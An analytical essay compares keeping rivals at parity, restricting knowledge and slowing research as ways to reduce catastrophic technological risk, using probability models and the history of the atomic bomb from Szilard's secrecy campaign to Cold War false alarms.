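# Keeping rival research groups at parity, restricting knowledge, or slowing research: which lowers the risk of catastrophic technology?

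## The three strategies and what each must achieve

A catastrophic technology could let a single group kill or subjugate people across a continent or the whole world. The group may be a state, a company, a laboratory or a handful of people. The atomic bomb is the best-known example. The most discussed candidates now are engineered pathogens, advanced artificial intelligence and molecular nanotechnology (the proposed building of machines and materials atom by atom).

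Most proposals for lowering the risk use one of three strategies. Parity means keeping several rival groups at similar capability in a technology, so that none has a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate or disarm all rivals. Restriction means limiting who can obtain knowledge, materials, equipment or finished systems, through secrecy, redaction, licensing or export control. Slowing research means reducing everyone's rate of progress on a technology, or halting it entirely.

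A government can try more than one of these strategies at once, but they tend to interfere with each other. For example, if the leader (the most capable competitor) stops selling equipment to a laggard (a competitor behind it), the restriction, if it works, widens the gap in capability between them and so works against parity. An agreed halt preserves whatever gap exists when it begins, which gives the laggard a reason to refuse it.

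The strategies also address different dangers. Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause mass harm or seize power. A shared accident is an unintended disaster, caused by one group, that harms everyone. Domination occurs when a leader gains a decisive advantage and imposes its will on the rest. It may involve misuse, but rivals may also give in because they know they would lose. Parity mainly addresses domination. Restriction mainly addresses misuse by newcomers and does little about a leader who already has the technology. Slowing research addresses all three dangers, but only while the slowdown lasts.

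### How parity could protect

The case for parity rests on several mechanisms. The most familiar is deterrence, which means preventing an act by making its author expect retaliation or failure. A group with peers knows that an attack may bring an equal blow in return. Equal capability does not guarantee deterrence, because the victim must still be able to retaliate after being hit first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recounts that American war plans leaned much more towards a pre-emptive nuclear strike before the mid-1960s, when both superpowers acquired forces that could survive one. Missile submarines helped most, since an attacker could not hope to find them all. Hardened silos were less clearly helpful, because enough missiles in silos to ensure retaliation could also be enough to threaten a disarming first strike. Two groups can therefore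 be at parity while each has most to gain by attacking first. Deterrence also fails against people who do not mind retaliation or whom nobody can identify, and it does not prevent accidents.

Parity can also lower risk by letting rivals watch each other. A laboratory with the same skills as its rival can tell what the rival's purchases and hiring mean, where an outsider would see nothing unusual. This works best on large programmes with easily visible facilities, and badly on five people in an ordinary building. Even a group that notices careless work at a rival's site may have no way to stop it.

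Parity also lets several groups work on a defence independently. If one group releases a pathogen, two others with comparable skill can each look for a vaccine, and one may succeed where the other fails. All this depends on a defence existing and on there being time to use it. In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) thought that nuclear weapons had already eliminated that time, so that even minor inventions might decide a war before anyone could devise a countermeasure.

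Finally, under parity no group has a decisive advantage, so no single group can dominate the others while parity lasts. Parity does not stop two groups from combining against a third, and it does not change each group's capacity for misuse or accidents.

Accidents are the weak point throughout, and rivalry can make them worse. Bostrom cites the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test, which American scientists expected to yield 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. Some years earlier, physicists had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom asks what the Manhattan Project's leaders would have done had they found a 1% chance of ignition and needed ten more years of study to settle the matter. They would have wanted everyone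 to wait but feared that Germany would not, and might well have gone ahead. A sole developer with no rival in sight could have taken the ten years. In formal models of technology races, too, close rivals cut corners on safety.

### Balance of power and power transition

Balance-of-power theory, which is older than any of these technologies, holds that states are safest when none can dominate the rest, because an even match makes aggression unprofitable. *The Balance of Power and War*, a teaching text, gives the usual reason: if one country is much more powerful than the rest, no other can check its ability to impose its will.

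The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued the reverse in 1958. Under his power transition theory, war is least likely when the dominant state is far ahead and most likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level or overtakes it. Challengers content with the existing order have little reason to fight, while dissatisfied ones already have a motive and gain the means as the gap closes. Later writers have added that shifting power makes promises hard to believe, since a rising state can break an agreement once it is stronger. Applied to technology, this suggests that even if three equal groups would deter one another, the years in which laggards catch up could be the most dangerous.

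Historical studies have not settled whether peace is more stable when power is evenly distributed or when one side is preponderant. Robert Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) describes mixed statistical results. Siverson and Tennefoss found an even distribution more stable, while Kim and Moul each found preponderance more stable. Richard Ned Lebow's *The Past and Future of War* examined wars from 1648 onwards and found support for neither theory. In his data, rising and dominant powers fought far more often over standing than over security or material interest. *Gravitating toward War*, a study of pairs of states, found that unequal pairs appear less prone to conflict, but that larger and more powerful states fight more in general. A state that builds up its strength to create a safe imbalance therefore also raises the risk of conflict by becoming more powerful.

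William Moul's *Balances of Power and European Great Power War, 1815–1939* tested a theory that parity encourages war because power cannot be measured precisely. This might happen because, when two sides are close, each can believe itself the stronger. The same would hold for laboratories whose real capability outsiders can only guess at. Moul (2003), in *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989*, also complained that researchers had mixed balances of power with balances of terror. Two armies of equal size may each hope to win, whereas two states with secure nuclear forces both expect ruin. Evidence about armies is therefore a weak guide to technologies that can destroy an opponent outright, and parity in such a technology keeps the peace only if it resembles the nuclear case.

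### What the number of groups does to the risk

Suppose that each of n groups has a chance q of causing a catastrophe in any given year. The chance that a given group causes none is 1 − q. The chance that all of them cause none is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Over y years the exponent becomes n × y. If q is 1%, the risk from one group is 1% a year and about 18% over twenty years. The risk from three such groups is about 3% a year and 45% over twenty years.

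| Groups | Risk per year, each at 1% | Risk over 20 years | Yearly chance per group that would match one group at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 18% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 33% | 0.50% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 45% | 0.33% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 63% | 0.20% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 87% | 0.10% |

Three groups are safer than one only if parity cuts each group's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to below about a third of a per cent, which would take more than a modest improvement in behaviour.

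The formula also shows what each strategy must do. Restriction must keep n small. Parity lets n rise, so it must lower q by more than enough to compensate. Slowing research delays the date from which the years are counted, so the slowdown must last until something else, such as a defence, has changed n and q.

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation survives once many of its members can end it. The median survival time is roughly 0.7 divided by n × q. For nuclear weapons, Sotos put n at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, but for biotechnology it could be vastly larger. To estimate how many people have the necessary skill, Sotos counted the people who had published five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about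 180,000. In a later essay, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), Sotos gave each of them a one-in-a-million yearly chance of creating a plague that ends civilisation. The median lifespan of civilisation is then 3.8 years, compared with 251 years if there are only 2,755 such people or organisations. A publication record is a crude proxy for the ability to build a weapon, and the one-in-a-million figure is an assumption. The exercise does show that when n is large, no plausible improvement in individual conduct offsets the risk from having so many capable people.

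The calculation makes three assumptions. The first is that the groups fail independently. If three groups copied the same flawed design and would all fail in the same circumstances, the combined risk would fall back towards that of one group. The second is that every group has the same q, although real groups differ. Two careful groups at 0.1% and a reckless one at 5% produce a combined risk of 5.2% a year, almost all of it from the reckless one, so the risk depends heavily on who the additional groups are. The third is that q stays fixed as n changes, although the dispute over parity is about whether rivals make one another more cautious or more hasty.

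The simple version also leaves out defence. Let s be the share of attacks that a defence stops. Each group's effective chance falls from q to q(1 − s), so three groups at 1% each carry the same combined risk as one such group facing no defence when s is about two-thirds. Parity might do better, because each attacker faces two capable rivals. If each rival independently stops a share s, an attack gets past both with probability (1 − s)², and the break-even value of s drops to about 42%. The three groups' combined yearly risk is then about 0.75% if s is 50%, below the lone group's 1%, and about 1.9% if s is 20%. If both rivals depend on the same vaccine or detector, the second rival adds no protection and the break-even value returns to about two-thirds. Parity therefore works best where defences are good and differ from one another, which has not so far been true for nuclear missiles or fast-spreading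 pathogens.

Defence against attack may do nothing to prevent accidents. The lone leader's 1% risk includes both accidents and deliberate harm. If parity among three groups eliminated deliberate harm, which is a generous assumption, but left each group's accident rate unchanged, the accident risk would triple. Parity would then lower the total risk only if accidents made up less than a third of the leader's risk. Much of the disagreement over parity is about whether this condition is met. Someone who fears a tyrant with a new weapon will think it easily is, while someone who fears a laboratory leak will not.

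The same problem affects the academic debate on nuclear proliferation. Jeffrey Knopf, in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, describes a group of "optimists" who see virtually no risk that nuclear weapons will go off if more countries obtain them. Since they also believe that nuclear deterrence greatly reduces the chance of major conventional war, many of them favour letting selected states acquire the bomb. Brito and Intriligator (1996), in *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, objected that such a conclusion depends on how much more careful each nuclear state becomes, which most models in economics and political science cannot quantify. They also thought that proliferation probably affects the risk of nuclear war mainly through accidents and other inadvertent behaviour, which deterrence does not prevent.

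### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom considers the extreme case of large n. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, so continued technological development will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the present condition, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed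 them. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom's leading example, "easy nukes", imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. This is an extreme form of parity, in which everyone has the same capability and nobody has a decisive advantage. Cities would still be destroyed, because among millions of people somebody will want to destroy one. The technology need not be that simple if a single use does enough damage. If a five-person team could, with a year's work, make a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom expects civilisation would last only a few years.

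The hypothesis covers other kinds of vulnerability too. In "safe first strike", a few powerful states have strong incentives to attack. This can happen between equals if their weapons would not survive a surprise attack. In "worse global warming", many people each do slight damage that adds up to disaster. In "surprising strangelets", named after a hypothetical particle-physics accident, everyone agrees to proceed with a technology they wrongly believe is safe. More caution could help there, provided that a less cautious group doesn't go ahead anyway.

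Bostrom doubts that restriction would be enough. A scientist who wants colleagues to keep a dangerous discovery quiet is unlikely to persuade them without explaining why, and the explanation spreads the discovery. Others will also find it independently. Controlling materials works when they are rare, like the fissile material for a nuclear bomb, but not when every household already has them. Screening staff can help in the early years, when only specialists in certain laboratories can use the technology. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with destructive motives would cut the risk from technologies like "easy nukes" by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person or many thousands, and with a range that wide, halving their number would seldom change whether it happens.

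The remaining strategy, on Bostrom's account, combines policing good enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction with global governance strong enough to bind states. In one illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, at a cost of perhaps $140 a year each, or less than 1% of world output. Bostrom acknowledges serious potential downsides but largely sets them aside. They are central to a comparison with parity, because an authority able to watch everyone and overrule every state would hold a decisive advantage by design. Preventing misuse by small groups in this way would therefore create the conditions for domination.

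The economist Robin Hanson, in an essay also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, questions whether the danger is growing. Many people say that small groups can do ever more damage with guns, germs or computer hacking, but Hanson had seen no data series showing this trend. He also warns that policy based on very unlikely extreme cases may turn out badly, much as extreme cases in court make bad law. It is fair to ask for data, but data on past attacks would give little warning of an invention that suddenly let small groups do far more damage. His argument seems stronger against building a surveillance state now than against taking precautions in particular fields.

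### Von Neumann's doubt and differential technological development

Precautions in particular fields depend on being able to hold back a dangerous technology while leaving the rest alone. In 1955 von Neumann, by then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued that this is impossible because useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that one can never "separate the lions from the lambs". Research that can be used for both good and harm is now called dual-use research. The sciences underlying it are so entangled that suppressing one technology would, in the long run, mean ending all technological progress.

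He drew on experience with military secrecy, which he thought had worked for perhaps five years. A lead of a few years can be useful in an arms race, but a ban has to last. Because a technology's harmful and useful applications are closely related, whoever breaks the ban gains a competitive edge, so enforcement would have to be worldwide. An authority capable of that could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems. He was not reassured by parity either, writing that two superpowers with such destructive potential offered "little chance of a purely passive equilibrium". He would have preferred states to give up war as an instrument of policy. If they did not, he expected safety to depend on a long series of small, correct decisions.

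The record since then partly supports von Neumann. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* surveys attempts to ban or control technologies. American export controls on encryption in the 1990s largely failed because code is easy to copy and move, and decades of drug prohibition have left production and use widespread. But a 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, most countries banned human reproductive cloning, and militarily useful weather modification, the subject of a 1977 treaty, has still not been developed. Sandberg concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces. They tend to fail when the technology is light and cheap, the incentives are strong and many parties have a stake. None of the bans was completely effective.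 Demand for cloning was very low, and interest in blinding lasers appears low too, so these successes do little to weaken von Neumann's argument, which concerned techniques that many people have good reason to want.

Differential technological development requires less than a lasting ban. Bostrom's principle is to slow dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten human survival, and to speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. The order in which inventions arrive matters even if every possible invention arrives eventually. A vaccine that exists before the engineered disease is far more useful than one that arrives five years after it. On this view, von Neumann's half-decade of secrecy could be enough if somebody uses it to finish the defence.

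Sandberg distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce the danger from another. The first makes the dangerous technology itself safer, like the electronic locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. The second defends against it without changing it, like new encryption methods that a quantum computer could not break, which engineers are racing to install before quantum computers can crack the present ones. The third replaces it, like the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals.

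The approach depends on predicting which research will be dangerous, and people often predict this poorly. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to design surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to block publication, and American engineers translated the work and used it for the stealth bomber. Prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, as when researchers set out to make a pathogen more transmissible. Bostrom adds that differential development is not enough on its own where destruction keeps a lasting advantage over protection.

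When many groups have comparable abilities, it is also easier to hasten protection than to delay danger. If many capable, well-meaning groups each judge separately whether a risky project is worthwhile, the project goes ahead as soon as one of them wrongly concludes that it is. This becomes nearly certain as the number of groups grows. Sandberg and others call this the unilateralist's curse. A protective project benefits from having many groups, because it needs only one willing funder and can start even if all the others mistakenly refuse.

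## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1970

The atomic bomb is the only technology on which people seriously tried all three strategies. The first was restricting knowledge, which was started by physicists rather than governments.

### Szilard's campaign for silence

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If one neutron striking an atomic nucleus released two more, those could strike further nuclei and release still more neutrons. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. By 1935 he wanted physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries to share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They rightly thought his version of the chain reaction at the time was unworkable, and they suspected him of wanting money from the patent.

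Uranium fission made the idea practical, and news of it reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work quiet. Fermi, who put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, replied "Nuts!" *Scientists with a secret* (Spencer Weart, 1976) recounts that both men wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing the possibility down and Szilard took to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

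In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris laboratory was the most likely to find the same results, and got no answer. In March Joliot's team published evidence that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found this too, but had asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them, and manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Prominent British physicists agreed, as did a rival group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed too, though he doubted it would work.

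Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy on principle and his team needed to publish first to win money for research on nuclear power. The team also doubted that everyone would honour a pact which, so far as they knew, came from two refugees with only loose ties to Columbia. A garbled American news release had led them to think that the key facts were already leaking. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). According to Weart, that paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. One refusal had undone an agreement that nearly everyone else accepted, an example of the unilateralist's curse.

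A second attempt succeeded a year later. Szilard withheld a paper on reactor design and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back one predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection published the first step of Turner's process, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send him all fission papers before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled American publication of fission research, with no government involvement. Bernstein notes in *Secrets* that when Berkeley chemists discovered plutonium that winter, they submitted their results to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed out of print until after the war. It helped Breit that a few editors handled almost every important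 American paper and that the German army was overrunning France.

### What the silence did

The main evidence that this silence hurt Germany concerns graphite. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, and Columbia kept the figure secret. The German physicist Walther Bothe measured a much higher absorption in January 1941. Germany gave up on graphite and never obtained enough heavy water. Weart thought that publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war, and Galison (2004), in *Removing Knowledge*, also attributes Germany's rejection of graphite to self-censorship.

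Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give strong reasons to doubt this. Fermi's figure for how readily a carbon nucleus captures a neutron was 3.0 millibarns. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German project, had already predicted the same figure in 1939, and Fermi probably reached it through experimental error, because his graphite was too impure to produce it. Germany's problem was impure graphite. Bothe's graphite, the purest that German industry made in quantity, contained impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. The best graphite in Fermi's first working reactor had the equivalent of 1.4 parts per million. American engineers reached that purity largely because they found an unusually clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Germany had lost its American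 supplies and needed its own coke for steel. By February 1942 the German army knew that boron had affected Bothe's result, but it judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. Seeing Fermi's figure might have led the Germans to doubt Bothe's sooner, but they would still have lacked the coke to make purer graphite.

Withholding Turner's paper seems to have achieved little more. By 1942 Heisenberg was telling German leaders that plutonium would make an explosive of "utterly unimaginable effect", according to the historian Mark Walker.

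The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov inferred that the United States had a secret fission project because American journals had stopped publishing on fission and nobody was citing his own discovery. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942. A review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books leaves open whether the letter alone made any difference. Soviet spies had been reporting on British and American work since soon after the German invasion of June 1941, and Högselius and Klüppelberg argue in *Bomb Geographies* that these reports made the Kremlin take the subject seriously. Soviet physicists had also learned a good deal before the censorship began. In February 1941, V. A. Maslov sent the Soviet defence commissar a letter urging military use of atomic energy, which drew on recent research, most of it published abroad.

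### The Manhattan Project and a mistaken race

The US Army took over the bomb project in 1942 and replaced the physicists' voluntary arrangement with compartmentalisation, under which people learned only what their own job required. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

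The secrecy worked against Germany. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how captured German physicists, whose conversations the British were secretly recording, reacted to the news of Hiroshima with disbelief. Early in 1945, German intelligence sent a list of questions about heavy water and reactor shielding to an agent in America whom the FBI controlled. The questions did not mention uranium enrichment, and the United States was by then already running industrial-scale graphite reactors. The scale of the American effort may have been a more valuable secret than any fact of physics. Heisenberg won continued funding in 1942 by arguing that the Americans were probably working on the problem, and firm proof might have won him much more.

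Compartmentalisation had drawbacks, including a higher risk of accidents. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled visiting the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where staff who did not know how uranium behaved were storing it in ways that could have started a chain reaction. He had to insist on being allowed to explain the physics to them. Quist's *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a guide for American classification officers, lists duplicated work and slower correction of errors among the drawbacks of secrecy in general.

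It also did not keep out the Soviet Union, which had several sources inside the project. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that America had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about it.

Fear of a German bomb drove the American effort, and the fear was reasonable for a time. Walker judges the two projects comparable until the summer of 1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who led the reactor work in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about the German project and assumed that it matched the American one in knowledge and effort. But the German army had decided a few months earlier that the research could not affect the outcome of the war, and had handed it to a civilian agency.

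*When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) traces how the Allies slowly learned that Germany had no bomb. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not rely on negative evidence while any real possibility of a German bomb remained. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies to inspect German laboratories, found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, once the German threat had receded.

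So for more than two years, the United States kept racing Germany after Germany had dropped out. Knowing this earlier might have made less difference than one would hope, because the project had Japan as another target by then and its managers had strong reasons to finish. Still, the episode shows that belief in a close rival is enough to sustain a race, and that secrecy on both sides can preserve that belief after the rival has dropped out.

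### Bohr, Hall and Fuchs

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and became a consultant to the Allied project. He expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb before long whatever America did, so any advantage from secrecy would be temporary. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the project before using the weapon, and to begin talks on controlling it. Bohr thought that if Stalin first learned of the bomb when it fell on a city, he would distrust any later offer and a race would follow.

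In an open letter to the United Nations in 1950, Bohr asked for an "open world", in which every country would give the others free access to information about its conditions and its science. Governments could then see that nobody was secretly preparing a decisive advantage. He was not proposing to hand over blueprints. His proposal extended the argument that rivals can watch one another from laboratories to whole societies. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz later applied it to molecular nanotechnology.

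Churchill was hostile, and in September 1944 he and Roosevelt agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians. It's hard to say what they gave up. Stalin already knew of the project, so an early disclosure would have done America little harm and might have built some trust. A full exchange was much less likely, since Stalin's rule depended on controlling what people knew and where they went. If the West alone had opened up, the Soviet Union, which was behind, would have learned from the West without revealing its own work.

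Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, acted on a cruder version of the argument. In October 1944 he offered information on the bomb to Soviet agents in New York. In the 1990s he said he had feared an American monopoly, especially if a post-war depression pushed the country towards fascism. He conceded that he had misjudged the Soviet state, but still thought he had been broadly right. He suggested that America might have dropped an atomic bomb on China in 1949 or the early 1950s if the Soviet Union had not had one.

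Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow more and better material than Hall did, and for a different reason. Fuchs was a German communist who took refuge in Britain and worked on the British project before going to Los Alamos. In his confession of January 1950, he said that he had had complete confidence in Soviet policy and had believed the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia fight each other to the death. Hall's reasoning would, at least in principle, have given him cause to help America if the Soviet Union had been ahead, but Fuchs's would not, because he was helping one side. Each man decided alone, on everyone else's behalf, based on a view of Soviet intentions that he could not check.

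The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, on 29 August 1949. Holloway concluded that without intelligence it could have built one by 1951 or 1952, which implies that intelligence saved roughly two to three years, though he and others often give the figure as one or two. A committee of the US Congress estimated in 1951 that espionage had saved at least 18 months. These estimates are counterfactual and depend on what was holding the Soviet project back, which for much of the time was a shortage of uranium. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, reportedly said that the uranium Soviet teams found in Germany in 1945 had saved about a year, so the captured stockpile may have mattered nearly as much as the spies.

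Espionage only partly explains why the Soviet test of 1949 came sooner than Washington expected. American officials and scientists had generally taken 1953 as the earliest probable date, according to the historian Vince Houghton. They had underestimated the Soviet program as badly as they had once overestimated Germany's. The bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the most important secret, that a bomb would work. The US government had also published an official technical history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, within days of the bombings. Physics Today (2012) recounts how nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania tried in the autumn of 1945 to see how much more they could work out from it by their own reasoning. They wrote a textbook, partly as a protest against restrictions on research.

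### The plans for international control

In early 1946, consultants to the State Department, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, proposed a way to prevent a nuclear arms race. Under their proposal, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. States would give up atomic weapons and keep only safer nuclear activities, such as running small research reactors.

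The consultants had rejected a simple ban with inspections. Oppenheimer (1955), in *The Open Mind*, which includes his May 1946 talk on the plan, explains that the peaceful and military uses of atomic energy are technically inseparable. Von Neumann later cited this as a reason to expect that control must fail, but Oppenheimer thought it made control possible. If the Authority did all the dangerous work, any national plant doing such work would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess its purpose. The Authority's staff would be at the front of the field and would know what to look for. Oppenheimer opposed giving the Authority a stock of bombs because he thought some state would be tempted to seize it.

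The plan also had parity as a fallback. The Authority would spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have plants within reach too. Nobody would hold finished bombs, so this parity would be at a low level, and the seizure would give other countries months of warning before any government had a usable weapon.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch took it to the United Nations in June 1946 with two changes. He added swift punishment for violators, and he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. America would give up its bombs only after a series of stages, once controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with states banning and destroying all atomic weapons first and settling the controls afterwards. In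 July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's approach in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

Each side asked the other to take the risk first. Under Baruch's staged plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its work while America still had bombs and the know-how to make more. Under Gromyko's plan, America would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union had done the same. Baruch's demand on the veto made refusal easier, but a milder proposal would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and expected to catch up, so he had little reason to accept a lasting American lead. In 1953 Oppenheimer wrote that the proposals had been dead for a long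 time, "to the surprise of only a few".

The United States fell back on restriction. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons "born secret", as it was later called. Galison explains that such information is classified from the moment anyone writes it down, even a private citizen with no access to secrets. *Secret Science* (Martin, Naylor and Staley, 2023) points out that the restrictions also covered reactor research and work with radioactive tracers. The Act also cut off Britain, which had helped to build the bomb and which tested its own in 1952. Classification officers, according to Galison, distinguish subjective secrets, such as the timing of an attack, from objective ones, such as the number of neutrons a fission releases. An objective secret is hard to keep for long because anyone with the right equipment can discover it by experiment.

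Another chance to slow research came after the Soviet test. In October 1949 a committee of scientific advisers under Oppenheimer recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times more powerful than the atomic bomb. Committee members Fermi and Isidor Rabi suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. The pledge would have needed little inspection, because other countries could detect a full-scale test. Truman ordered the work to proceed in January 1950, largely because he believed the Soviet Union would go ahead anyway. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. If Sakharov was right, Truman lost little by refusing, but he never tested whether the Soviets would agree. Hall had hoped that a Soviet bomb would restrain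 America, but its first clear effect was to speed up work on a much larger weapon.

### Why no nuclear war followed

The only two nuclear attacks happened while a single state had the bomb, which is the best evidence for Hall's view. Yet the United States then kept its monopoly for four years without attacking the Soviet Union or forcing it out of eastern Europe, perhaps partly because its advantage was smaller than it looked. In mid-1948, when Soviet forces were blockading Berlin, the United States had only about 50 bombs.

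The Soviet test did not bring numerical parity either. In 1962 the United States had more than 25,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,300. Oppenheimer had argued in 1953 that such a gap might not matter, because America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not, in any deep strategic sense, offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth. He compared the two powers to "two scorpions in a bottle", each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 fits his argument. President Kennedy had far more warheads but still accepted a compromise, secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey, because even a few Soviet warheads on American cities would have been a catastrophe.

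Deterrence explains less about the wars in which only one side had the bomb. American leaders considered nuclear strikes during the Korean War and the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s, when China had no nuclear weapons, but decided against them each time. One reason was that they feared the Soviet Union, China's ally, and to that extent Hall may have been right. But allied governments also objected, commanders wanted to save bombs for a war in Europe, and there was a growing sense that nuclear weapons were different from other weapons and should never be used. Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan.

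Accidents and false alarms are a separate risk, because no one involved intended to start a war. The US Defense Department has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In one of them, a bomber broke up over North Carolina in January 1961 and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of the bombs from exploding.

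A lone nuclear power could have had that accident. It could not have had the false alarms, which exist only because a rival might attack:

- On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its captain had lost contact with Moscow and, by one crew member's account, ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo before a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him down.
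- In November 1979 American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers needed several minutes to rule it out.
- In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five.

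Petrov's reasoning depended on both deterrence and luck. He doubted that America would attack with only five missiles, because leaving Soviet forces intact would have been suicidal. But he would not have had that reason for doubt if the glitch had shown 500 missiles, and another officer in his place might have passed the warning to his superiors.

The absence of nuclear war doesn't show how large the risk was. More than 77 years have passed since the first Soviet test. If the chance of nuclear war had been a constant 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years would be 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%. At 2% a year it would be 21%, and at 4% about 4%. So the record is good evidence against a risk of 4% a year or more, but we can't use it to tell a risk of 1% from one of 0.01%. Over a century, a 1% annual risk would make nuclear war more likely than not, while a 0.01% annual risk would add up to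 a chance of about 1%.

The small number of nuclear states surely helped. A false alarm requires a pair of hostile states, and n states form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Two states make one pair, five make ten and nine make 36. The formula overstates the danger because many pairs are friendly, such as Britain and France, but it suggests that each additional rival can add more risk than the last. For most of the Cold War, only one pair had thousands of weapons ready to fire at each other, and even that pair had several close calls.

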